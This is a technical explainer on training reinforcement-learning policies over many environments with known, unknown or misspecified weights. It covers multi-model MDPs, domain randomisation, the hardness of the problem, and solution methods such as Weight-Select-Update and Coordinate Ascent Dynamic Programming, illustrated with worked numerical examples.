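# Training Reinforcement-Learning Policies over Many Environments When Their Distribution Is Known, Unknown or Inaccurate

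## What is a weighted objective over environments?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. The textbook setting has a single environment, such as one board game or one robot arm, but many practical problems involve a range of possible environments. Two medical studies may give different estimates of how fast a disease progresses, or an engineer may train a controller in simulation with only rough figures for the masses and delays of the real machine. The designer still wants one decision rule and needs a single number to compare candidates. The usual choice is to average a rule's scores across all the environments, giving more weight to the more likely ones.

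The standard model of one environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a) for each step. A policy π is a rule that picks the next action, possibly at random. A memoryless policy uses only the current state and time step, while a history-dependent policy may also use earlier states, actions and rewards. The return J(π) is the policy's total reward over an episode, averaged over the randomness in the transitions and the policy. Many papers also discount rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t for some γ below 1. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17.

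Now take M environments that share their states and actions but differ in transition probabilities, rewards or both. Write J_m(π) for the return of π in environment m, and give each environment a weight w_m, with the weights adding up to 1. The weighted objective is

J_w(π) = Σ_m w_m J_m(π).

Steimle, Kaufman and Denton (2021) developed this version in *Multi-model Markov decision processes* with medical treatment and screening in mind. Competing data sources are common in those fields, and the choice of source can change the recommended policy. In robotics, the family of environments is usually continuous. A vector ξ of masses, friction coefficients and delays identifies the environment, and a density p(ξ) replaces the list of weights. The sum then becomes an integral, J(θ) = ∫ J(θ, ξ) p(ξ) dξ, where θ denotes the policy's adjustable parameters. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*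 (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021), a review of the robotics work, writes this integral as an expectation over ξ.

A small example shows how much the weights matter. It has two environments, E1 with probability w and E2 with probability 1 − w, and three policies to choose from.

| Policy | Return in E1 | Return in E2 | Weighted objective | At w = 0.2 | At w = 0.5 | At w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
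| A | 10 | 0 | 10w | 2.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 8(1 − w) | 6.4 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 6w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + w | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

B beats C when 8 − 8w > 5 + w, or w < 1/3. A beats C when 10w > 5 + w, or w > 5/9. Between 1/3 and 5/9, C is the best policy, even though it is not the best policy in either environment. Solving E1 and E2 separately and then picking the better of the two solutions would therefore never find C.

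Scaling an environment's rewards affects the ranking of policies in the same way as changing its weight. Suppose w = 0.4, where C is best, but the rewards in E1 had been recorded in units half the size, so that every return there doubles. A now scores 8 and C scores 7.8, the same ranking that a weight of 4/7 on E1 would give with the original rewards. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025), which takes its environments from different experts and optimises for the worst of them, similarly warns that an expert who uses large rewards can bias the policy towards that expert's environment, so the experts should calibrate their rewards to one scale.

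All this assumes that the policy receives no label for the environment it is in. Chance or an opponent fixes the environment before the episode starts, and the policy has to act without being sure which one it got, so the weights determine how it compromises between them. Multi-task reinforcement learning often drops this assumption. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026), for instance, the policy gets a task identifier along with the state, and the standard objective is the average over k tasks. A sufficiently flexible policy with such a label could play A in E1 and B in E2, for a weighted return of 9 at w = 0.5, compared with 5.5 for C. It would do the same at any other w, so the weights would not affect its choices.

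### Where the weights come from

Su and Petrik (2024), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, say the weights can come from expert judgement, Bayesian estimation from data, or a uniform default. They add that earlier work on multi-model MDPs either assumed the decision maker's weights were accurate or set them all equal.

Bayesian updating starts from prior weights, multiplies each by the probability that its environment gives to the observed data, and rescales the results to add up to 1. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) gives a card game as an example. A deck holds either two copies of card 1 and one of card 2, or the reverse, and the player starts with weights of 1/4 and 3/4 on the two decks. If the first draw is card 2, the weights become 1/7 and 6/7, and if it is card 1, they become 2/5 and 3/5.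 The same calculation can be done before training, on logged data. For robots that handle rope-like objects, *A Distributional Treatment of Real2Sim2Real for Object-Centric Agent Adaptation* (2025) infers a posterior over physical parameters from real observations and uses it as the training distribution. Ideally, this posterior is narrower than a wide uniform prior and concentrated near the true values.

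Equal weights are roughly neutral for a short list of environments, although adding a near-duplicate of one environment doubles its influence. For continuous parameters, the meaning of "uniform" depends on the chosen bounds and scale. A mass drawn uniformly between 1 and 100 kg exceeds 10 kg about 91% of the time, compared with 50% if its logarithm is drawn uniformly over the same range. *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the common approach as a uniform distribution over manually defined limits, and notes that limits set too wide can reduce performance at test time.

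In most robotics papers, the designer of the simulator chooses the whole distribution. Training one policy on simulated environments drawn from a chosen distribution is called domain randomisation. The designer decides which quantities vary and when. Muratore and colleagues list inertia, friction, actuator delays, motor efficiency and sensor noise, along with lighting and camera position for robots that rely on images. Drawing new parameters once per episode is the most common practice, though Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks a rigorous theoretical justification. Redrawing at every time step would greatly increase the variance and can also break the simulated physics. If the side lengths of stacked cubes change partway through an episode, for example, the cubes either lose contact or intersect.

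Designers tend to choose weights according to how much robustness they want. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a wider distribution covers larger errors in the simulator but makes learning harder and can make the policy more conservative. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) adds that a policy trained on a wide distribution may act cautiously even on the nominal robot, and that implausible combinations of parameters can lead it to learn the wrong behaviour. For precision tasks, it recommends measuring the important dynamics first and randomising only over the remaining uncertainty.

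The weights w_m can be either frequencies or degrees of belief, and the mathematics of training is the same for both. If a company ships ten thousand robots, w_m can be the fraction of robots of type m, and the weighted objective is then close to the fleet's actual average return. If there is one robot with one unknown friction coefficient, w_m is a degree of belief, and the owner will get a single J_m(π) rather than the average. A low return in an unlikely environment is a small loss to the fleet but possibly ruinous for the single robot's owner, which is one reason to consider objectives other than the average.

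### Four states of knowledge about the weights

When the environments and accurate weights are given, the remaining problem is computational. This is the setting of multi-model MDPs, which Bordais and Raskin call the prior semantics. A single draw from a fixed, known distribution selects the environment, and a policy's value is its expected performance.

In a weaker position, the designer does not know the distribution and has only a finite set of environments sampled from it. *Dynamic Subgoal-based Exploration via Bayesian Optimization* (2019) addresses this setting, with a possibly infinite set of environments and no assumption that their distribution is known. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) addresses a harder version, in which each sampled environment is known only through intervals around its transition probabilities.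 It combines both sources of uncertainty into one high-confidence guarantee for unseen environments.

The designer may also have definite weights that are misspecified, meaning that the training distribution differs from the one met in deployment. Almost all domain randomisation could have this problem. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) contrasts the original practice of choosing broad uniform ranges that look reasonable with fitting the distribution to data from the real system. The paper treats the real system as one fixed environment whose parameters the learner never observes, so any spread in the training distribution reflects ignorance about that system.

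Finally, there may be no distribution, or none that anyone can justify. Bordais and Raskin's universal semantics covers this case by letting an adversary choose the environment and scoring a policy by its worst result. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* draws a related contrast between an agent that needs a known prior over MDPs and one judged against the policy that would have been best in hindsight.

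These situations can occur together in a single project. An engineer who randomises a simulator knows the training weights exactly because she set them, so a theorem about known weights applies to her training run. But the same weights may not describe the robots in the field, and training can't show whether they do.

### Terms used in the guarantees

Most training methods improve a policy by following a gradient: they estimate how the weighted objective changes with each adjustable number in the policy, and move in the direction that raises it. A stationary point is a policy at which the gradient offers no further improvement. It need not be a good policy. Suppose two environments are equally likely, and each has two rooms. In one environment, turning right in both rooms pays 11; in the other, turning left in both pays 8; any wrong turn ends the episode with nothing. If a memoryless policy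 turns right with probability p in the first room and q in the second, the weighted objective is

5.5pq + 4(1 − p)(1 − q).

Always turning left scores 4, and always turning right scores 5.5. From always turning left, a small increase in p or q lowers the score, so gradient training that reaches this policy stays there. Training that starts from p = q = 0.5 reaches the better policy, but training that starts from p = q = 0.4 reaches the worse one.

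Global convergence guarantees that training approaches the best policy in the class instead of getting stuck at a worse one. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove it in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* for a single MDP when the policy has a separate entry for every state and action. Su and Petrik caution that we cannot expect the same guarantee for a weighted average over several MDPs.

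A policy's regret in an environment is the return of the best policy for that environment minus the policy's own return. In the three-policy example, C has a regret of 10 − 6 = 4 in E1 and 8 − 5 = 3 in E2. Fickinger and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap, the loss when a policy moves from simulator to machine, as a regret of this kind. Su and Petrik point out that minimising average regret and maximising the weighted objective pick the same policy. This is because the best return in each environment is a constant, so the average regret is a fixed number minus J_w(π). With w = 0.5 that number is 9, and C's average regret is 9 − 5.5 = 3.5. Minimising regret and maximising return are no longer equivalent when the worst case replaces the average.

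Measuring how wrong a distribution is requires a distance between distributions. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For a finite family of environments, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the weights. With two environments, it is the absolute difference in w. If training used w = 0.5 and the true value is 0.9, the distance is 0.4.

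The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ_m p_m ln(p_m / q_m), measures how far p departs from q. It depends on the order of the two distributions. From the true weights (0.9, 0.1) to the training weights (0.5, 0.5) it is about 0.37, and in the other direction it is about 0.51. It is infinite if p gives positive probability to something that q rules out. If a designer trains on E1 alone, the KL divergence from the true distribution to the training distribution is therefore infinite, however rare E2 is, while the total variation distance is only the probability of E2. *Deep-water and shallow-water limits of statistical equilibria* (2024), a mathematics paper on wave equations, defines both measures and states Pinsker's inequality, which says that the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. A small KL divergence therefore guarantees a small total variation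 distance, but a small total variation distance does not guarantee a small KL divergence.

Neither measure accounts for how similar the environments are. For example, the uniform distributions of friction from 0.50 to 0.60 and from 0.61 to 0.71 are at total variation distance 1, the maximum, although the difference might hardly affect a robot.

### Three errors

A trained policy can fall short in deployment for three separate reasons, and most theorems in this area bound only one or two of them. Let q be the distribution in deployment, p the distribution from which the training environments come, and p̂ the equal-weight average over the environments actually drawn, so that J_p̂ is the sample-average objective. If π̂ is the policy that training produced, its shortfall in deployment against the best policy in the same class is at most

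[max J_p̂ − J_p̂(π̂)] + 2 max |J_p̂ − J_p| + 2 max |J_p − J_q|,

where each maximum runs over the policies in the class. The bracket is the optimisation error: training stopped at something worse than the best policy for its own objective. The middle term comes from sampling error, because a finite collection of environments misrepresents the distribution behind it. The last comes from error in the distribution, because p was not the right distribution to begin with. The factors of 2 appear because the argument swaps one objective for another twice, once for the trained policy and once for its best competitor.

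Sampling error can be large even in the three-policy example. Suppose the true w is 0.5, so that C is best, and a designer draws ten environments and chooses the policy that does best on them. The designer chooses C only if four or five of the ten draws are E1, which happens 45% of the time. If six or more are E1, the designer chooses A, and if three or fewer are, B.

Domain randomisation usually draws new environment parameters at every episode, so the policy has no fixed sample of environments to overfit. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026), which studies the method for linear control problems, contrasts this with older approaches that fixed a set of environments at the outset. Fresh draws make each gradient estimate noisier, which slows the optimisation, and they are possible only where the designer can keep drawing environments.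 *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) uses 100 training environments in one experiment and bounds the policy's success rate on new environments from the same distribution. It then extends the bound to test environments whose obstacles follow a different size distribution, provided the divergence between the two distributions stays under a stated limit.

The formula omits the loss caused by a limited policy class. It compares the trained policy with the best policy in its class, so if the class contains no good policy, all three terms can be zero and the return still poor. This can happen when the network is too small, or when the task needs memory and the policy has none.

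## How is a policy computed when the environments and their weights are given?

In a multi-model MDP, the designer knows every transition probability and reward in each of M environments and has a trusted weight for each environment. The model has S states, A actions and episodes of T steps. A memoryless policy is a table with one entry for each state at each time step.

A policy with memory could use its past observations to work out which environment it is in, so it may score higher. But Steimle (2019), in *Stochastic Dynamic Optimization Under Ambiguity*, concentrates on memoryless policies, mainly because a doctor can follow a guideline that depends only on the patient's current readings. The guideline also shouldn't choose actions at random, and Steimle proves that it never needs to. If we fix the policy at every step except one, the weighted objective is a linear function of the action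 probabilities at that step. It therefore reaches its maximum when one action has all the probability, so at least one of the best memoryless policies is deterministic.

That leaves A^(ST) candidate tables, a finite but usually enormous number. With 4 states, 4 actions and 4 steps, there are about 4.3 billion.

### Why the problem is hard

In a single environment, backward induction finds the best policy without searching through the tables. It starts at the last step, finds the best action in each state and records its value. It then moves back one step and uses those values to find the best actions there. This works because the best action in a state doesn't depend on how the policy got there.

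With several environments, the best action in a state depends on how likely each environment is when the policy is in that state. That likelihood depends on the policy's earlier actions, which backward induction hasn't yet chosen when it picks the action for that state.

Steimle shows that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, and credits an earlier proof to Le Tallec. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. "Fast" means that the running time grows only as a polynomial in the size of the input. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

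The proof turns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, into a multi-model MDP. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, such as "not u1, or not u2, or u3" and "u1, or u2, or not u4". Each variable becomes a state in which the policy chooses true or false, and each clause becomes an environment. In the environment for the first clause, choosing false at u1 satisfies the clause and ends the episode without cost. Choosing true leads to u2, where choosing false would also satisfy the clause. If none of the chosen values satisfies the clause, the policy incurs a cost of 1. Each environment is trivial to solve on its own, but the policy has no information about which one it is in. It therefore has to give each variable the same value in all of them, and its weighted cost is zero only if those values satisfy every clause. An algorithm that always found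 the best policy would therefore solve 3-SAT.

The argument works for any positive weights. It uses one environment per clause, so it doesn't show that problems with only two or three environments are hard. NP-hardness is also a worst-case result, so many particular problems may be much easier.

The weighted objective is still easier than some alternatives. A deterministic table is short, and a computer can quickly check its score by evaluating it in each environment, so the question "is there a memoryless policy worth at least B?" is in NP. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) studies the version that has no weights and scores a policy by its worst environment. There the same question is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. That class of problems includes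 NP and may be larger. Policies for the worst case sometimes need to randomise, so checking tables of single actions is no longer enough.

### Exact methods

Integer programming can still find the best policy when the problem is small. Steimle's formulation has a variable π_t(a | s) for each state, action and step, equal to 1 if the policy takes that action and 0 if not. It also has a variable v_{t,m}(s) for the reward that the policy will still collect in environment m from state s at step t. For every action, the program requires

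v_{t,m}(s) ≤ r_m(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P_m(s′ | s, a) v_{t+1,m}(s′) + K(1 − π_t(a | s)),

where K is a large constant. For the chosen action the last term is zero, and the inequality ties the value to that action's consequences. For every other action, K is large enough to make the inequality irrelevant. The π variables have no index m, which forces the policy to act identically in all environments.

Solvers begin by allowing fractional values of π, and a large constant K then permits values far above what any real policy could achieve. The resulting bounds are weak, so the solver has to examine many more cases. Steimle reduces K separately for each environment, state and step, to the gap between the largest and smallest possible future reward. In her initial experiments, moderately sized problems were solvable, but the solution time rose noticeably with problem size, especially with the number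 of steps.

Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models*, avoid K with a method called policy-based branch-and-bound. The algorithm first lets each environment have its own policy, so backward induction can solve the M environments separately. The weighted sum of their best returns is an upper bound on the score of any shared policy. If the separate policies disagree at some state and step, the algorithm creates one branch for each possible action there and requires every environment's policy to take that action. It then solves the environments again within each branch, which gives a new bound no higher than before. The algorithm discards a branch and everything below it when the branch's bound falls below the score of a complete shared policy it has already found.

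In the worst case this takes time proportional to M T S² A^(ST+1). This is linear in the number of environments, M, and exponential in the number of states, S, times the number of steps, T, so adding environments increases the running time much less than adding steps. On test problems about machine maintenance, the method outperformed both the integer program and its branch-and-cut version, and solved some problems that the integer program could not. *Policy-based branch-and-bound for infinite-horizon Multi-model Markov decision processes* (Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton, 2021) applies the approach to problems without a fixed final step.

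### Averaging the transition probabilities

The simplest approximation merges the environments into one. It computes

P̄(s′ | s, a) = Σ_m w_m P_m(s′ | s, a) and r̄(s, a) = Σ_m w_m r_m(s, a),

and solves the resulting MDP by backward induction. The optimisation literature calls this the mean value problem.

The averaged model can give the wrong probability for a sequence of outcomes, because averaging is equivalent to drawing a new environment at every step. For example, if two environments are equally likely, and every attempt succeeds in one and fails in the other, the probability of two successes in a row is 1/2, because both attempts happen in the same environment. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds independently with probability 1/2, so the probability of two successes is 1/4.

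This can change the decision. If two successes earn a reward of 1 and the alternative is a safe reward of 0.4, the attempts are worth 0.5 and are the better choice. The averaged model values them at 0.25, so the policy takes the safe reward. When a task needs only one success, the averaged model overvalues repeated attempts instead. The true probability that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 1/2, but in the averaged model it is above 99.9%.

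Averaging gives the exact answer if the environments share their starting distribution and transition probabilities and differ only in rewards. Any given policy then visits each state as often in one environment as in another, so its average return across the environments equals its return under the averaged rewards. Averaging can also do well if the environments are nearly alike. Steimle and colleagues found that as the variance among the environments grew, solving the full problem instead of the averaged one tended to give a larger gain but take longer.

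Steimle measured the loss from averaging on random problems. She started with 4 states, 4 actions, 4 environments and 4 steps, and varied one of these numbers at a time. The loss was 3.5% on average and 51.9% in the worst case, compared with the integer program's solution, which was within 1% of optimal.

### Weight-Select-Update

Weight-Select-Update (WSU) keeps the environments separate. Like backward induction, it starts at the last step and works towards the first. At each state it calculates, for every action a and environment m, the immediate reward plus the future reward under the actions it has already chosen for later steps:

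q_{t,m}(s, a) = r_m(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P_m(s′ | s, a) v_{t+1,m}(s′).

The algorithm selects the action with the largest sum Σ_m w_m q_{t,m}(s, a), which weights the action's value in each environment by that environment's initial weight. It then sets v_{t,m}(s) for each environment to the selected action's value in that environment and moves back one time step.

This fixes the error in the example of repeated attempts. The value of continuing after a first success is 1 in the good environment and 0 in the bad one, and WSU passes both values back to the start. There it computes the correct value, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and selects the attempts over the safe payment.

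WSU evaluates its own policy correctly in each environment, but it wrongly uses the initial weights at every state, even though reaching a state can be strong evidence about the environment. Steimle gives a counterexample with weights of 0.8 on environment 1 and 0.2 on environment 2. In environment 1, the policy goes from the starting state to a state B with probability 0.1 whichever action it takes. In environment 2, it reaches B with probability 0.9 if it takes action 1 and 0.1 if it takes action 2. At B, action 1 gives a reward of 1 only in environment 2, and action 2 gives a reward of 1 only in environment 1.

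The best policy takes action 1 both times and scores 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. (The dissertation prints 0.72, which multiplies 0.9 by the wrong weight.) At B, WSU compares 0.2 with 0.8, takes action 2 and scores only 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The odds start at 4 to 1 in favour of environment 1, but reaching B after taking action 1 changes them. The probability of being in environment 1 and at B is then 0.08, and the probability of being in environment 2 and at B is 0.18, so the odds are 9 to 4 in favour of environment 2.

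On Steimle's random problems, though, WSU lost less than 0.01% on average and at most 1.0%. I expect these problems make WSU look better than it is. Steimle drew every transition probability at random and then rescaled them, so in every environment each action can lead to every state, usually with a moderate probability. Reaching a particular state is therefore weak evidence about which environment it is, so the initial weights remain nearly right.

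### Coordinate Ascent Dynamic Programming

Su and Petrik replace the initial weights with weights that depend on the state, the step and the policy. Their algorithm is Coordinate Ascent Dynamic Programming (CADP). For a policy π, let b_{t,m}(s) be the joint probability that the environment is m and that the policy is in state s at step t. At the first step this is the environment's weight times the probability μ(s) of starting in s:

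b_{1,m}(s) = w_m μ(s).

Each later step follows from the one before:

b_{t+1,m}(s′) = Σ_{s,a} P_m(s′ | s, a) π_t(a | s) b_{t,m}(s).

The recursion runs separately for each environment, because the environment never changes during an episode. Dividing b_{t,m}(s) by its sum over all environments gives the probability of environment m given only that the state at step t is s. This division doesn't affect which action is best, so CADP skips it.

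These weights also give the gradient of the weighted objective:

∂J_w / ∂π_t(a | s) = Σ_m b_{t,m}(s) q_{t,m}(s, a).

To see why, split an episode at step t. The rewards before t don't depend on the action probabilities at t. The rewards from t onwards add up to

Σ_s Σ_a π_t(a | s) Σ_m b_{t,m}(s) q_{t,m}(s, a).

Here b depends only on what the policy does before step t, and q only on what it does afterwards. If we fix the policy at all other steps, the objective is therefore linear in the action probabilities at step t, so the best action in each state is the one with the largest Σ_m b_{t,m}(s) q_{t,m}(s, a).

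CADP starts with any policy, such as the one from WSU, and repeats two passes:

1. A forward pass computes b for the current policy at every step.
2. A backward pass goes from step T to step 1, picks the best action in each state using those weights, and updates the values in every environment.

It stops when a round no longer raises the weighted objective.

CADP works because its backward pass updates the steps from last to first. When it changes step t, the earlier steps are unchanged, so the weights from the forward pass are still correct. The later steps have already changed, but q includes those changes. Each update therefore finds the best choice for one step given the rest of the policy, so the objective can't fall. Each round either raises the objective or ends the algorithm, so CADP never returns to an earlier policy. Because there are finitely many deterministic policies, it must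 eventually stop.

Each round takes time proportional to T S² A M, about the same as solving every environment once. Recomputing everything after each update would take time proportional to T² S³ A² M. The number of rounds could still be exponential in the worst case.

In the counterexample for WSU, suppose WSU chooses action 1 at the start and action 2 at B. CADP then computes weights of 0.08 and 0.18 at B, switches to action 1 there, and reaches the best score of 0.18. However, the two actions at the start are tied under WSU, so it could also choose action 2 there. The weights at B would then be 0.08 and 0.02, CADP would leave the policy unchanged, and the score would stay at 0.08.

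### Why CADP can stop at a local maximum

The guarantee covers changes at one step at a time, and sometimes the policy has to change at two steps together. Consider two equally likely environments with two steps. In environment 1, only action 0 at the first step leads to a state x, and in environment 2 only action 1 does. At x, action 0 pays 2 in environment 1, and action 1 pays 4 in environment 2. Everything else pays 0. If p and q are the probabilities of action 1 at the first step and at x, the weighted objective is

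(1 − p)(1 − q) + 2pq.

The policy (0, 0), which takes action 0 both times, scores 1. Changing either action alone lowers the score to 0, while changing both raises it to 2. Small changes in p and q don't help either, because near (0, 0) the objective falls at a rate of 1 in each of them. CADP therefore stays at (0, 0) if it starts there.

The result here depends on the starting policy. WSU compares the values 1 and 2 at x and chooses action 1. It then chooses action 1 at the first step as well, so it finds the best policy without CADP. Averaging also chooses action 1 at x, but in the averaged model both first actions reach x with probability 1/2, so they tie. If the tie is broken in favor of action 0, the policy scores 0, and CADP improves it only to (0, 0).

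Branch-and-bound solves the same problem in a few steps. Solving the environments separately gives an upper bound of (2 + 4)/2 = 3. Requiring action 0 at the first step lowers the bound to 1, and requiring action 1 lowers it to 2. The second branch already contains a shared policy worth 2, so the algorithm can discard the first. Proving optimality this way is much harder with 20 states and 50 steps. Running CADP from several starting policies is a useful precaution that takes little computation, but it doesn't prove what the best score is.

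### How well CADP does in experiments

Su and Petrik tested CADP on five domains. They sampled training environments from a posterior distribution, gave them equal weights, and evaluated each policy on a separate sample of test environments.

| Domain | States | Actions | Training environments | Test environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverswim, an exploration problem | 20 | 2 | 100 | 700 |
| Population, a pest-control problem | 51 | 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
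| Small population | 51 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Inventory management | 20 | 11 | 100 | 200 |
| HIV treatment | 4 | 3 | 50 | 50 |

Episodes lasted 15 steps for HIV and 50 steps elsewhere. CADP started from the WSU policy. The comparison included two gradient methods, mirror descent and natural gradient, and MixTS, a sampling method that uses memory. An "oracle" that knows the true environment gives an upper limit, which no policy without that knowledge may be able to reach. The mean returns on the test environments were as follows, with higher numbers better and HIV in thousands:

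| Method | Riverswim | Population | Small population | Inventory | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADP | 204 | −361 | −1067 | 323 | 42 |
| WSU | 203 | −542 | −1915 | 323 | 42 |
| Averaging | 201 | −704 | −2147 | 323 | 42 |
| Mirror descent | 181 | −1650 | −3676 | 314 | 42 |
| Natural gradient | 203 | −542 | −1915 | 323 | 42 |
| MixTS | 167 | −1761 | −2857 | 327 | −1 |
| Oracle | 210 | −168 | −882 | 332 | 53 |

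Nearly all of CADP's advantage over WSU comes from the two pest-control problems. It closes about 82% of the gap between WSU and the oracle on the small one and about 48% on the large one. The standard deviation of returns on the small problem falls from 3119 to 1986. On the other three domains, CADP, WSU and averaging are within a few points of each other, so a designer would gain little from CADP, the more elaborate method, on similar problems.

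CADP scores highest on every domain except Inventory, where MixTS scores 327 and CADP scores 323. MixTS does much worse than CADP on the other four domains, so memory doesn't guarantee a better result. Su and Petrik also tried QMDP and POMCP, two solvers for partially observable problems, which treat the environment as a hidden part of the state. Both scored below CADP on Riverswim and HIV, and neither finished within 900 minutes on the other three domains.

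Local maxima caused no visible trouble on the small population problem. Su and Petrik started CADP from WSU, from averaging and from a random policy, and the returns were essentially identical from the third round onwards. That is reassuring for this problem, but all three runs could have reached the same suboptimal policy. The experiments have no exact solutions to compare with, and the oracle can't replace them because its margin over CADP includes the benefit of knowing the environment.

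CADP took two to six times as long as WSU. On the large population problem, it took 70 minutes, compared with 34 for WSU and 28 for averaging. On the small population problem, it took 5.4 minutes, compared with 0.95 for WSU and 0.36 for averaging, and on the remaining domains it finished in under a minute. Su and Petrik state that CADP takes 3 to 10 times as long as averaging, but in their own run times the ratio ranges from about 2.5 on the large population problem to about 26 on HIV, where both methods finish in a fraction of a second. All these runs store a separate value for every state, step and environment, which comes to about 2.5 million numbers for the large population problem, which has only 51 states.

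## When does the policy need memory?

A memoryless policy takes the same action in every episode that reaches a given state at a given step. CADP chooses that action using one set of environment weights for all those episodes, even if some of those episodes included a transition possible in only one environment. A history-dependent policy can use such evidence or ignore it, so the best history-dependent policy always scores at least as high as the best memoryless one. The gap depends on how quickly an episode reveals its environment and how many steps remain afterwards.

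### The environment as a hidden state

If the policy doesn't observe which environment it is in, the problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), meaning that the policy sees only part of the state. Su and Petrik define the full state as the pair (m, s), where m is the environment and s is the state within it. The policy observes only s. The environment m stays fixed during an episode, whereas the hidden part of the state in a general POMDP can change. Researchers also call this problem a latent MDP, or a Bayes-adaptive MDP when the prior covers unknown transition probabilities and rewards more generally.

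Everything useful in the history fits into the belief b_t(m), the probability of environment m given all the observations so far. It starts at the weight w_m. Suppose that action a in state s then leads to state s′ and reward r. As *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the update, both observations count as evidence:

b_{t+1}(m) ∝ b_t(m) P_m(s′ | s, a) R_m(r | s, a),

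where R_m(r | s, a) is the probability of that reward in environment m. This is the card-deck calculation again, including the rescaling, repeated at every step.

Backward induction works once the belief is part of the state. If each environment has a fixed reward for each state and action, the value of being in state s with belief b is

V_t(s, b) = max_a Σ_m b(m) [r_m(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P_m(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′, b′)],

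where b′ is the belief after observing s′ and the reward. A policy that always takes the maximising action is Bayes-optimal. It may choose an action with a low immediate reward if the result will sharpen the belief enough to improve later choices. Averaging the transition probabilities gives no credit for such tests, because in the averaged model no observation says anything about the next step.

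*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) points out that a Bayes-optimal policy can't beat an oracle policy, which knows the environment. In Su and Petrik's experiments, the oracle scored about 3% better than CADP on Riverswim and 26% better on HIV, so memory could improve on CADP by at most that much. The real gain may be much smaller, because a policy with memory still has to spend time identifying the environment.

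### Why the Bayes-optimal policy is hard to compute

For a finite list of M environments, updating the belief takes M multiplications and a rescaling. Planning is harder because there can be so many beliefs to plan for. With 4 states and 4 actions, ten steps allow up to 16^10 different histories, about 1.1 trillion, and each can produce a different belief.

Finding the best history-dependent policy is PSPACE-hard, a result that *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) credits to Steimle and colleagues. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of storage, however long it takes. It contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger. *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes* (2022) adds that storing a history-dependent policy takes exponential space.

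Approximation helps in some cases. With two environments, the belief is a single number between 0 and 1, so backward induction over a fine grid of beliefs is practical, but with 100 environments the grid would need 99 dimensions. *Learning is planning* (2012) notes that even keeping every action's value within a small error of the Bayes-optimal one is intractable in general. However, an algorithm can often come close on all but a polynomial number of steps. *VariBASed* (2026) still calls the exact problem intractable for most interesting cases and uses a neural network to approximate the belief.

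### Swapped payoffs

A small example shows how much reward a policy can lose without memory. Two environments, E1 and E2, are equally likely, and each has one state and two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 in E1 and 0 in E2, and action 2 gives a reward of 0 in E1 and 1 in E2.

If a memoryless policy takes action 1 with probability p_t at step t, its expected reward at that step is p_t in E1 and 1 − p_t in E2. The average is 1/2 whatever p_t is, so every memoryless policy averages T/2 over T steps. A policy with memory also averages 1/2 on the first step, but it can identify the environment from the first reward and then earn 1 on each of the remaining T − 1 steps. Its average total is then T − 1/2. Over 100 steps, a policy with memory can therefore average 99.5, while a memoryless policy averages 50.

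Su and Petrik state a theorem about this kind of loss: on some problems, no memoryless policy has sublinear regret. They measure regret against the best history-dependent policy, rather than against the best policy for each environment. The inequality in the theorem appears to contain a mistake, though. It says that no memoryless policy π and constants c > 0 and t′ > 0 satisfy

R_t(π) ≤ c·t for all t ≥ t′.

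If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the regret over t steps can't exceed t, so every policy satisfies this with c = 1. The intended claim must be that there is a problem, with constants c > 0 and t′ > 0, on which every memoryless policy has

R_t(π) ≥ c·t for all t ≥ t′.

With the swapped payoffs, no policy can average more than 1/2 on the first step or more than 1 on any later step, so the best possible score is T − 1/2. Every memoryless policy scores T/2 on average, so its regret is (T − 1/2) − T/2 = (T − 1)/2, which is at least T/4 for all T ≥ 2.

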